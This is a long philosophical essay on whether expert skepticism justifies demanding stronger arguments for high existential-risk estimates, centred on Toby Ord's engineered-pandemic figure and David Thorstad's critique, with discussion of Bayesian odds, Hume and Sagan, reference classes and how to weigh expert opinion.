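# Expert Doubt and the Burden of Argument for Extreme Existential-Risk Claims

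## The argument and the concepts it uses

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. None has ever happened, so people have to estimate its probability by argument rather than from past cases. Some estimates are far higher than what most people with relevant expertise seem to believe. A common reply to such an outlier estimate (one far from most of the experts' estimates) is that people should start from a low probability because of expert doubt, and go far above it only with unusually strong support.

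One dispute illustrates the reply. In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a survey of the threats to humanity's long-term future. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones, a more than 300-fold difference. The 1 in 30 is a large part of his total of 1 in 6 for all risks this century, which 80,000 Hours reported in podcast episode *#72* when the book came out. Ord warned readers not to take the figures as precise, because he meant them to show the right order of magnitude.

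David Thorstad, a Vanderbilt philosopher who had earlier worked on the same questions at Oxford, replied in December 2023 in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. Thorstad (2023) wrote that most experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's claim, and so "we should demand especially detailed and strong arguments from Ord". He then examined the book's arguments on pandemics and found that they fell well short of that standard. Whether the people he cites can fairly be called "most experts" is a separate dispute.

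### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the reply runs as follows.

1. Most people with relevant expertise give the claim a much lower probability than its proponent does. To test this, a reader has to decide whose doubt counts and then find out what those people believe.
2. Their doubt warrants a low starting probability for the claim. Here the tasks are to decide whether the claim is improbable or only alarming, to check how reliable expert doubt is, to decide how far to defer to it, and to turn the result into a number.
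3. Only strong evidence can raise a low starting probability far. This is a matter of arithmetic, and the task is to calculate how strong the evidence must be.
4. The evidence on offer is not strong. Testing this means going through the case for the risk.
5. So others should reject the estimate. What remains is to decide what a person should believe and do when the case falls short.

Thorstad presents his reply differently. Nearly all of his post is about the weakness of Ord's evidence. He takes the experts' doubt from earlier posts in the same series and moves from it to the demand for strong arguments in a single sentence. That sentence contains the inference from doubt to a low starting probability, on which much of his reply depends.

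A critic can also reach a low starting probability without mentioning experts. Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert, in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, asked Thorstad why 1 in 6 should seem less plausible than 1 in 600. He appealed to base rates, saying that many species last for millions of years and that he could name only one mammal that a disease had wiped out, a rat on a single island. *Critical Review of The Precipice* gives a different reason for caution, the long and poor record of people who predicted the end of the world. Evidence that experts are less doubtful than Thorstad thinks would weaken the five-step argument but would not affect either of these reasons.

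### Probability, odds and evidence

The arithmetic in the third step is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 30 corresponds to odds of 1 to 29, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 to odds of 1 to 9,999.

The starting probability, which statisticians call the prior, is the probability a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. It need not be a guess made in ignorance, since it can already contain everything the person knew beforehand. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a new piece of evidence. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. One rule connects them:

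new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the probability of a fire in a kitchen on a given evening is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. The smoke alarm always sounds when there is a fire. It also sounds on 1 in 100 evenings without a fire, because of burnt toast. Hearing the alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 100, and the new odds are 100 to 999, a probability of about 9 percent. The alarm has made a fire about ninety times more probable, but burnt toast is still the more likely cause. Now suppose someone had left a pan of oil on the flame, and the starting probability was 1 in 10. The same alarm would then give odds of 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 percent.

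So two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still reach very different probabilities. They can also disagree about the likelihood ratio, and that disagreement is easy to miss because a vivid fact may not be much more probable under one view than under the other. A fact that is equally probable under both has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Counting the same fact twice is a related problem. Thorstad complains that Ord relies largely on familiar facts about biological risk that the skeptical experts also accept. If the experts' low probability already takes those facts into account, nobody who starts from that probability can use them again to revise it.

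Pierson raised a good objection to all this. A person in 1750 who predicted that humans would reach the moon or eradicate smallpox would have been right, but would have sounded absurd and had very little evidence to offer. In his reply to Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad granted that implausible things happen every day, but said that what matters is how likely someone searching a haystack is to recognise a needle on finding one, and how likely they are to mistake hay for a needle. The first probability divided by the second is a likelihood ratio. For every correct prediction made in 1750, there were presumably thousands of false ones that sounded much the same. A method that is equally likely to accept a true prediction and a false one has a ratio of 1, even if many of the predictions it accepts turn out to be true.

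Applying the rule to Ord's estimate takes some care, because the estimate is itself a probability. Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic by 2100, so he thinks it probably will not happen. He and his critics disagree about how probable it is, given all the evidence.

### Three conclusions, and a burden

"Reject the estimate" can mean at least three things, and Thorstad's post contains all of them.

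It can mean that something the proponent asserts is false. Ord writes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought to destroy humanity, and Thorstad flatly denies this. A critic needs evidence to show that such an assertion is false, and expert doubt about the overall risk does not provide it.

Doubting a risk estimate can mean thinking that the number is too high. Leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1 and 3.3 percent. Thorstad calls these estimates "a bit too high", though the same post describes 1 in 30 as astoundingly high. Pierson and Gibert report him as saying that, if he had to name a figure for the total risk, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6. A critic who says an estimate is too high is making a claim about the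 risk, and should give some account of the right figure or at least an upper limit.

It can also mean that the proponent has not yet given others enough reason to believe the number. Thorstad takes this position at the start of the post, where he says he will argue that Ord does not provide sufficient support for his estimates. He does the same on particular points. When Ord suggests that the logic of deterrence might push states to build a pathogen that threatens everyone, Thorstad objects that one sentence is too little to establish this, but he does not call it false.

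The last conclusion is the easiest to reach, since it only requires examining the case offered, and it is the one the five steps support most directly. The argument does not show that Ord's number is wrong. To conclude that the number is too high, and not just unsupported, the critic needs the low starting probability, so the second step has to hold.

The burden of argument is the amount of support a proponent must supply before others should accept a claim. It is a rule about who must give reasons to whom, and it is separate from how probable the claim is. A prosecutor carries the burden in court even when everyone in the room thinks the accused probably did it, while the owner of a lottery ticket owes nobody an argument even though the ticket will almost certainly lose. When a proponent fails to meet the burden, the listener goes back to the starting probability, which is low only if there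 was already good reason for it to be low.

A failed argument can count as evidence against a claim only when a better argument would probably have turned up if the claim were true. Thorstad says that he has pressed effective altruists for a detailed account of how a pandemic could end humanity, and that they told him the details were too dangerous to share. If they do withhold such details, the public case would look weak whether or not a stronger private one existed. Its weakness is therefore less evidence against the claim than it seems, though the secrecy doesn't make the public case any stronger.

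### From Hume to Sagan

The idea that unlikely claims need more support is much older than any talk of existential risk. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces it to seventeenth- and eighteenth-century debates over miracles. He quotes an Anglican clergyman, Arthur Ashley Sykes, who conceded in 1740 that extraordinary facts lose credibility when nobody offers "extraordinary proof" of them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the idea its famous statement eight years later in his essay "Of Miracles", where he wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". His test, as given in Hume (1902), *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, is to believe testimony of a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports.

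Hume compared the two without putting numbers on them, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did early in the next century. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, an English translation, Laplace (1902) says that the more extraordinary an event is, the greater its need of "strong proofs", because witnesses can lie or be mistaken, and those explanations become more likely as the event itself becomes less probable. He says that people sort possible events into classes and find an event extraordinary when its class has very few members. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls is therefore extraordinary, while drawing the number 475,813 from a million numbers seems ordinary, although its probability is the same.

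A later chapter of the essay shows why that difference matters, using the example of a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. If he reports that a white ball was drawn from an urn of 999 black balls and one white, the probability that he is right is 9 in 1,008, less than 1 percent. If he reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers, the probability is 9 in 10. Both events started at 1 in 1,000. But when a black ball is drawn, the only lie he can tell is that it was white, while a witness lying about the number has 999 false answers to choose from and would seldom pick 79. In terms of the odds rule, his report has a likelihood ratio of 9 in the first case and 8,991 in the second. Ordinary testimony can therefore overcome a low starting probability when false testimony of that particular kind would be rare.

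The modern slogan dates from the 1970s. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in 1975 that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. He later said that he had adapted the thought from Hume and Laplace, according to the mailing-list discussion *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*. The earliest printed use of the familiar wording given there is by the astronomer Carl Sagan, in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Sagan repeated it in a 1979 book when discussing levitation, alien spacecraft and similar claims. Deming notes that in the same passage Sagan placed the burden of proof on those who make the proposals but also said that people should certainly pursue the extraordinary, so the slogan was not originally a reason to ignore such claims.

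Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which causes much of the later trouble. The evidence for an extraordinary claim need not be new or exotic. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example of Julius Caesar's last breath: anyone alive inhales some of its molecules every minute, which sounds incredible but follows from textbook facts about the atmosphere. Whether disagreement with the experts is enough to make a claim extraordinary matters more for the dispute with Ord. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics (Part 6)*, introduces high estimates of existential risk as claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary". When Pierson and Gibert asked him what the word meant, he said he just meant implausible, and that the question then mostly became one about priors. Being implausible is a different standard from being regarded as extraordinary by most observers. The software developer Hal Finney,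 whom *Epistemics* quotes by way of a critic, connected the two, arguing that anyone who accepts Sagan's slogan should want a high degree of justification before departing from the majority view.

Deming takes the opposite view, reading Hume to mean that a claim is extraordinary only when a great mass of observations contradicts that exact claim. Novelty or conflict with human consensus is not enough. Ten million falling stones are not evidence that an aeroplane can't fly, because stones have no engines or wings. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is not extraordinary by that standard, since nobody has watched advanced biotechnology run its course. But the same would be true of an estimate of 9 in 10, and of almost any prediction about a technology without a history, so Deming's definition protects new ideas but gives no way to tell the wild ones from the rest.

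## Deciding whether the claim is improbable or only alarming

Deming and Thorstad disagree about what makes a claim extraordinary, but on either view a claim has to be definite before anyone can judge it. A claim about risk must specify an event, a cause, a date and a probability. Ord's estimate specifies all four, but people who repeat it often change one.

Thorstad gives the end date for Ord's estimate as 2100. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the table of figures in Ord's book, the table covers the next hundred years, which run to 2120. If biotechnology grows more dangerous each decade, those last twenty years could account for more than a fifth of the risk. The post also quotes Ord as saying that each figure could easily be three times higher or lower, which puts the risk from engineered pandemics between about 1 in 90 and 1 in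 10. The bottom of that range is close to the 1 percent that Thorstad sometimes calls a bit too high, so some of their disagreement falls within Ord's own margin of error.

The critic and the proponent may also have different causes in mind. The critic may be picturing one disease that kills everyone, while the proponent is counting a disease followed by famine and war. In *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) say that no credible work shows how a natural pandemic could be the primary cause of extinction, but that one could plausibly contribute alongside other disasters.

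Most of the confusion is about which event the claim describes. If 10 percent of people died, at least twice the share that the 1918 influenza killed, about 800 million people would be dead and more than 7 billion would still be alive. Extinction would leave no one alive. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, since Ord also counts a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. Extinction can't be more probable than either of the other two events, because it would include both. But 10 percent of people could die without extinction following, so someone can consistently think that a pandemic killing that many is fairly likely this century and that extinction is almost out of the question. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which therefore asked about catastrophic risk as well as existential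 risk.

Even careful writers confuse extinction with the broader category of existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that two other researchers consider full extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, "although" Ord's estimate is as high as 1 in 30. But Ord's figure includes permanent collapse, so both estimates could be right.

### Improbable, grave or rarely believed

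Once the claim is definite, a person who calls it extraordinary could mean that it is improbable given what is known, that it would be grave if true, or that few people believe it. These often go together, but not always. Astronomers hardly dispute that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, which is a grave prospect. Getting twenty heads in a row is improbable but unimportant. A newly proved theorem may be certain even though only one person believes it.

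Thorstad's *Epistemics* starts from what most observers think but ends by asking for more evidence because extraordinary claims "are themselves unlikely". Its two main examples also differ in kind. The economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that alien craft may account for some UFO sightings is improbable given what anyone knows about the sky. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim is that bad monetary policy at the Bank of Japan cost the country trillions of dollars. Thorstad grants that governments sometimes get economic policy badly wrong, so this kind of event is not bizarre. The claim stands out because the sum is huge and an amateur was contradicting the professionals.

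Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, a page from an online encyclopedia, argues that a claim should get a lower starting probability only if it is improbable. It gives two signs of improbability: the claim contains complicated or precise details that nothing yet supports, or it violates a deep and well-tested regularity in how the world works. Grave consequences, expensive remedies and the number of believers should not affect the starting probability.

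The page's main example is global warming, as it would look to someone who knew physics but had never seen a temperature record. The claim is that adding a lot of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere will heat the Earth. The consequences are enormous, but they have no effect on whether heat escapes into space. That depends on how carbon dioxide interacts with infrared light. Since the gas traps heat, more of it should trap more, so the claim is ordinary. A skeptic might answer that the average summer temperature in Freedonia, an imaginary country, has never exceeded 30 degrees. Warming would break that pattern, but Arbital gives priority to the behaviour of the gas, because physicists know it much more precisely and because it comes earlier in the chain of cause and effect.

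The second example is about motives. A stranger offers to rent out his New York apartment for $2,000 a month. He may well be running a scam, but many people own apartments in New York. His motive to lie lowers the likelihood ratio of his word but doesn't change the starting probability that he owns one, so the tenant needs somewhat better evidence of an ordinary kind. Similarly, people repeat alarming predictions because they are alarming, and some gain money or attention by doing so. That is a good reason to check the source, but it doesn't make the predicted event less likely.

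If scientists would rarely agree on something false, their agreement is fairly strong evidence, and by the same reasoning their doubt can be strong evidence against Ord's claim. Arbital treats this doubt as evidence separate from the starting probability, whereas the five-step argument includes it in the starting probability. Both methods give the same final probability as long as nobody counts the doubt twice, so Arbital's approach still requires taking it into account. But that approach does rule out calling a claim improbable just because it is unpopular, without asking how often the doubters are right.

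The two criteria don't produce a number, and the page presents them only as rules of thumb that might one day follow from a formal theory of induction.

### Whether high stakes call for more evidence

A well-known line by Sagan seems to contradict all this: "Apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than claims about matters with lower stakes. The line comes from the first sentence of *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. It is also the opening quotation of *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a survey of 67 published estimates.

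Sagan was about to make an apocalyptic prediction himself. He and four colleagues had calculated that dust and smoke from a nuclear war would darken and chill the Earth, an effect soon named nuclear winter. He then described how they had tested the result with several dozen war scenarios, half a dozen confirming calculations by others and a conference of almost 100 scientists. Critics used the sentence against him. One of them, the physicist Russell Seitz, says in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) that the extraordinary evidence never arrived and that the process behind the claims was far from transparent. Sagan hadn't said how much higher the standard should be, so there was no way to settle whether he had met it.

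Sagan's line fails as a rule about probability, for the reason Arbital gives. Soot blocks the same amount of sunlight whether or not billions of people depend on the harvest. But the line makes good sense as a rule about how thoroughly to investigate a claim. Arbital's example is a buyer who pays a third party to check the title to a San Francisco house. It isn't unusual for someone to own a house there, but with millions of dollars at stake, removing a small doubt is worth the fee. The rest of Sagan's opening fits the second reading better. He says that people resist such predictions partly out of denial, that policymakers may fear a rebuke for having built the weapons, and that the stakes are too high to let any of this influence the assessment.

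He did get more investigation. A National Academies volume describes a 1985 international study by hundreds of scientists from about 20 countries, and a report by the US National Research Council that called nuclear winter a "clear possibility". These studies didn't end the argument. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one recent team that estimates a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, and another that expects much less soot and milder effects.

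The line might also be about how much evidence we need before acting. A town would want strong evidence before abandoning the valley below a dam, though a single report of a crack is enough to send an inspector. But high stakes can also be a reason to act on less evidence, because ignoring a real crack is dangerous too. Some philosophers think that high stakes raise the bar for believing something outright, as opposed to finding it probable. Even if they are right, the stakes don't change the probability, and Ord is only asserting a probability.

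### Detailed claims and broad ones

A claim's unsupported detail is a much better reason to give it a low starting probability than its seriousness is. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) criticizes confident claims about the far future for such detail. He invents a future in which captors tie everybody up and play them Christmas carols without end, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nobody has refuted this scenario, but anyone can make up countless others just as specific. Since no two of them can both come true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 percent or more. The default for such a claim is therefore a tiny probability, and anyone who wants a larger one has to argue for it.

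Thorstad is really arguing against the "time of perils" hypothesis, which many people rely on when they argue that preventing extinction is enormously valuable. In its strong versions, existential risk is now very high, will fall to a ten-thousandth or less of its present level within a few centuries, and will then stay there for perhaps a million or a billion years. Each of these conditions rules out more alternatives. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad's post criticises, replied in the comments that futures full of carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils. That seems right, and counting rival hypotheses can't show which of them deserve more probability. Thorstad accepts that people have to compare the hypotheses on their merits, but he denies that anyone may start from 1 percent without doing so.

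It is less clear that this helps against Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. In his post on pandemics, Thorstad says that most events pose an existential risk of 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻²⁰ or even less, and that Ord therefore owes a solid argument even for his 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. But Ord's claim about engineered pandemics doesn't specify a pathogen, culprit, motive or year, so it covers a vast number of detailed scenarios, and its probability is the sum of theirs. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* makes this reply about AI, arguing that skeptics picture a handful of scenarios and find them improbable, when there are vastly more ways for things to go wrong. The arithmetic supports the general point, since twenty independent routes with a 1 in 1,000 chance each add up to about 2 percent.

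Engineered pandemics offer several routes to catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "wildfire" outbreak that shuts down food, water and power supplies, and a "stealth" one that infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill. They also mention crop pathogens and mirror bacteria, which are synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to stop these bacteria.

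But the essay on AI shows a weak point in this reply. It derives ruin from five "axioms", including that AI never gets worse and that nobody can stop it once it is smarter than people. The conclusion is broad, but it depends on all five axioms. One commenter added that people always think their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by that standard no claim would look extraordinary to the person making it.

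Every route to a pandemic catastrophe must also end with nearly everyone dead, in every kind of place where people live, or with damage that the survivors can never repair. If there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that any pathogen could do this, the total risk could not exceed 1 in 1,000, even if a million people tried to build one. Ord's claim differs from the Christmas carols example because it allows the disaster to start in many ways, but that doesn't justify an estimate of 1 in 30 when the outcome must be so extreme.

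### The fossil record and past plagues

Another way to find a starting probability is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which someone can count how often the outcome occurred. The obvious one for extinction is the survival of the human species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that natural causes give humanity a constant annual extinction rate, μ. The probability of surviving for t years is then

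P(survival) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 1 in 10, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 become roughly 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Both cover all natural causes combined, known or unknown. A risk of 1 in 30 per century is far above either, so if it exists, it must come from something absent for nearly all of that time.

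Humans could only ever observe a history in which they survived, which could bias this method. In the authors' basic model, where the ability to study the past arises by chance at a steady rate, accounting for this raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. Some species under constant threat would survive long enough to study their past, but most of those would have developed science early and would see only a short history behind them. The method fails if scientific ability always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop, which the authors consider implausible.

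The record for disease is also reassuring. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infection contributed to 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and they put the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. The great bubonic plagues killed 25 to 50 percent of people in the regions they struck, and Ord, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, infers that civilisation would probably survive similar losses worldwide. The Americas are a harder case for that inference. By one estimate, epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous population after Europeans arrived. Those peoples did not die out, but much of what they had built did not survive, though they were also fighting off invaders at the time.

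The choice of reference class matters even for natural pandemics. Thorstad says nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include one existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that COVID-19 is the wrong comparison because people fear something much deadlier. The useful exercise is to imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics and ask how many would kill more than half of those infected, and what would happen then.

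The difficulty is more basic with engineered pandemics. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bounds give no guarantee about dangers humanity's ancestors never faced, such as biological warfare. A designer might combine traits that don't occur together in nature, and could release several agents at once. As the techniques get cheaper, more people will be able to try. Past survival is an imperfect guide even to natural pandemics, because people now travel by air and depend on fragile global systems, although medicine is far better. Ord himself puts natural pandemics in his chapter on future risks. The fossil record is also evidence about extinction, and can't show how a global civilisation copes with collapse, because none existed then.

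Models can substitute for missing cases, but not very well. Beard and colleagues describe two groups that estimated the danger of a pandemic from the same kind of influenza research. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment would fail, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

People live scattered across the planet, and societies have recovered from terrible losses, which is encouraging whether a pandemic is natural or engineered. The historical record therefore gives good grounds for assigning a low starting probability to natural pandemics, and weaker grounds for assigning one to engineered pandemics. It doesn't set a firm upper limit on the risk from engineered pandemics, but that isn't evidence that the risk is high.

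### What would have to be unusual about the world?

Arbital suggests a test that works without a reference class, which is to ask whether the predicted outcome or its absence would need a new fact to explain it. If carbon dioxide had gone up and temperatures had not, an observer would look for some unknown fact to explain it, such as extra plant growth absorbing the gas. Warming needed no such fact, so the prediction of warming was the ordinary claim.

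For Ord's subject, the test gives a clear answer to the claim that an engineered pandemic *will* destroy humanity's future by 2120. That claim could fail for any number of dull reasons, for instance that nobody builds the pathogen or that it dies out, so it is extraordinary. A chance of 1 in 30 is a weaker claim. To see how much weaker, divide the path into five stages. A pathogen that could do it must be possible, someone must make it, it must get out, defences must fail almost everywhere, and any survivors must never recover. If each stage had an even chance given the ones before it, the total would be 1 in 32. For a total of 1 in 10,000, each would need a chance of about 16 percent. (Cutting the path into more stages doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, since the probability of each stage then has to go up.)

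The next step is to ask which stages would require something unprecedented. Making the pathogen would partly continue an existing trend, since the cost of sequencing a genome has, as Ord notes, fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. Pathogens have also leaked from laboratories before. There is no precedent for the other three stages, which are a disease much worse than any on record, defences that fail on every continent, and a collapse that lasts forever. A proponent needs evidence for these three stages, and a longer list of laboratory accidents would not provide it.

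We should also ask what would have to be true for the risk to be negligible. There might have to be a biological limit that stops a pathogen from being both extremely contagious and extremely lethal, or defences that stay ahead of attackers for a hundred years. Neither is certain. But asking only this question biases the answer towards a higher risk. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* objects to asking how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, on the grounds that the question seems to assume a high starting probability that evidence must then lower, while other people start with a low probability and expect to be given arguments for raising it.

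## Deciding whose doubt counts

Most readers can't judge whether a pathogen could be both extremely contagious and extremely lethal, so they rely on people who know more. The first step of the argument against Ord's estimate is a claim about what these experts believe. Before counting the experts who doubt the estimate, a reader has to decide who qualifies as an expert and whether their doubt is relevant to the claim.

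Suppose twenty people tell a town that its old bridge would survive the worst flood in a century. Their opinion is weak evidence if they are the painters who maintain the railings, if they are engineers who have only ever checked whether the bridge can carry lorries, or if they have all read the same inspector's report and never seen the bridge. And if the owner picked them from a longer list because they had already called the bridge safe, the town would have heard the same answer whatever condition the bridge was in.

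A group's doubt is good evidence against a claim when the group's expertise covers the question, it has considered that question rather than a nearby one, its members judged independently, and nobody selected them for their answer. These conditions come in degrees, so a group that does badly on one of them may still supply some evidence. Finding fault with the doubters doesn't make the claim more probable than it was before anyone consulted them.

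### Which expertise covers the question

In *Deference to Experts*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip contrasts the idea of an expert as someone the public treats as an authority with the idea of an expert as someone with a reliable record of being right. Outsiders can easily recognise experts of the first kind but may have good reasons not to trust them. Outsiders would do well to trust the second kind, but can hardly identify them because checking their record takes some of the knowledge that outsiders lack.

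Goldman (2001) distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert" in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities. An expert in the strong sense holds a large body of true beliefs about a field and can use them to answer new questions. An expert in the weak sense knows only the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so weak expertise may be the most that anyone can show on that subject.

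Ord's claim also covers too much for any one profession to judge. Virologists can say whether a sufficiently dangerous pathogen is possible, while people who study weapons programmes know more about who might build it. Laboratory safety specialists know how pathogens escape, and epidemiologists know how outbreaks end. Historians and economists may be best able to judge whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild, though perhaps no profession can. A commenter on the forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* therefore suggested asking virologists specific questions, such as whether a beginner could carry out the key laboratory techniques, instead of asking how much they fear a pandemic. That seems right, though someone still has to combine the answers, and no profession specialises in that.

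### Goldman's five tests

Goldman mainly asks what a layperson can do when two experts disagree about a subject the layperson doesn't understand. He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of each expert's competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

A layperson usually can't tell whether an argument's technical premises are true, but can sometimes see that one expert answers everything the other says, while the other never manages a reply. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise, and warns that a polished debater can give the same impression. The test also requires both experts to be present. Thorstad was answering a book, so his having the last word is no evidence of who knows more.

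Credentials help less than they seem to in deciding whose doubt counts. Goldman points out that authorities certify people who have mastered the authorities' approved methods and accept what those authorities regard as the basic facts. Agreement among people with doctorates in a field therefore partly reflects how they were selected.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because a layperson who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias. For instance, researchers competing for money may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence.

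In the dispute over pandemics, this test works against both sides. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has awarded more than $290 million for biosecurity, with a special concern for engineered pandemics, according to *We don't know how concerned experts are*. People who study that danger benefit when others take it seriously. But a virologist who runs gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus new abilities, has a reason to find the danger small. The US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza until someone had weighed the risks against the benefits, as Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) mention in *Assessing the bioweapons threat*.

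Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence laypeople have for deciding whom to trust. Laypeople can't check an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it was right. A correct prediction of human extinction couldn't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be alive to observe the outcome.

The remaining test is the number of experts on each side, and it is the one on which Thorstad's reply to Ord depends.

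### Thorstad's sample of experts

Thorstad's claim about "most experts" rests on earlier parts of his series. In the tenth, he concludes that "experts widely believe that existential biorisk in this century is quite low". He cites as evidence a group of health researchers from King's College London, an expert panel on bioweapons that one of those researchers had convened, and a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues.

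A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum checked this and objected that it amounted to two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. Another asked what the numerator and denominator were supposed to be, but allowed that Thorstad might be right. The second reader also complained that the eleventh part reported only the low estimates of superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts) from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. It left out the tournament's domain experts, who put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at about 1 percent. The reader said the gap between 1 percent and Ord's 3.3 percent was hardly deep skepticism. The gap may be even smaller, since Ord's figure also includes permanent collapse.

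Thorstad didn't pick his eleven specialists at random, and it is doubtful that they were all answering the question that Ord's estimate raises. These are bigger problems than the small number. If eleven randomly chosen specialists had all doubted Ord's claim, that would be impressive, because in an evenly split field it would happen only once in 2,048 tries.

The King's College paper is the better of the two. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) set out to correct five "myths" about synthetic biology, a field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. They dispute the fear that published genome sequences, cheap DNA and falling skill requirements will let people outside professional laboratories, including terrorists, obtain dangerous pathogens. They know this subject. Two of them had spent over a decade at meetings on biological weapons and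 arms control, as Lentzos, Jefferson and Marris describe in another paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*.

Still, their question is related to Ord's but not the same. Ord's 1 in 30 covers governments as well as terrorists, and most of a century of further progress in biology. Someone can accept that amateurs won't build a superweapon and still be afraid of states, as Filippa Lentzos is. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2017), she argues that Gates was directing attention to the wrong people, and warns that states might develop novel weapons to use on unprepared enemies or to make up for weak conventional forces. She calls the risk that barriers to such weapons will fall "very real". The Biologist later published an interview with her under the headline *The experiments we're doing today are riskier than they've ever been*. This doesn't show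 that Lentzos would accept an estimate anywhere near Ord's, but it does show that her doubt about terrorists can't simply be counted as doubt about engineered pandemics. Her disagreement with Gates is also partly about priorities, and a person can rank one danger below another without thinking it has a low probability.

Sarpong's paper is much further from the question. *Do-it-yourself (DiY) science* (Sarpong, Ofosu and colleagues, 2020), apparently the work Thorstad means, surveys studies of amateur laboratories to explain why the movement is growing. Three of its four authors gave a business school as their address. They may understand the movement well, but a virologist would have little reason to defer to them about pandemics.

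The sample also does badly on independence. The three King's College authors belonged to the same department and research centre, and had reported together on a workshop there in February 2014. Jefferson and colleagues describe scientists, policy experts and journalists at the workshop discussing whether the fears were realistic or exaggerated. One of the three authors then convened the panel and chose its four members. Even if the members made up their own minds, people tend to invite colleagues whose judgment they already respect.

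Thorstad's sources support a narrower claim, that some well-informed people think terrorists would find it very hard to build a catastrophic biological weapon. This counts against Ord's estimate because it suggests that one route to catastrophe is less likely. But it doesn't show what most experts think about existential catastrophe by 2100, so the first step of the argument remains unproven. The forum readers produced no evidence that most experts agree with Ord, and *We don’t know how concerned experts are* argues that the existing surveys are too small or too biased to settle the matter.

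### Denial, silence and the wrong decade

Much of what people call expert doubt is silence. Suppose the US government commissions a report on the dangers of pathogen research, and the authors write hundreds of pages without mentioning human extinction. They may have considered extinction and dismissed it. But the officials may only have wanted to know whether to fund certain influenza experiments, which they could decide without considering anything worse than a pandemic that kills millions. The authors may also have left extinction out to avoid sounding alarmist.

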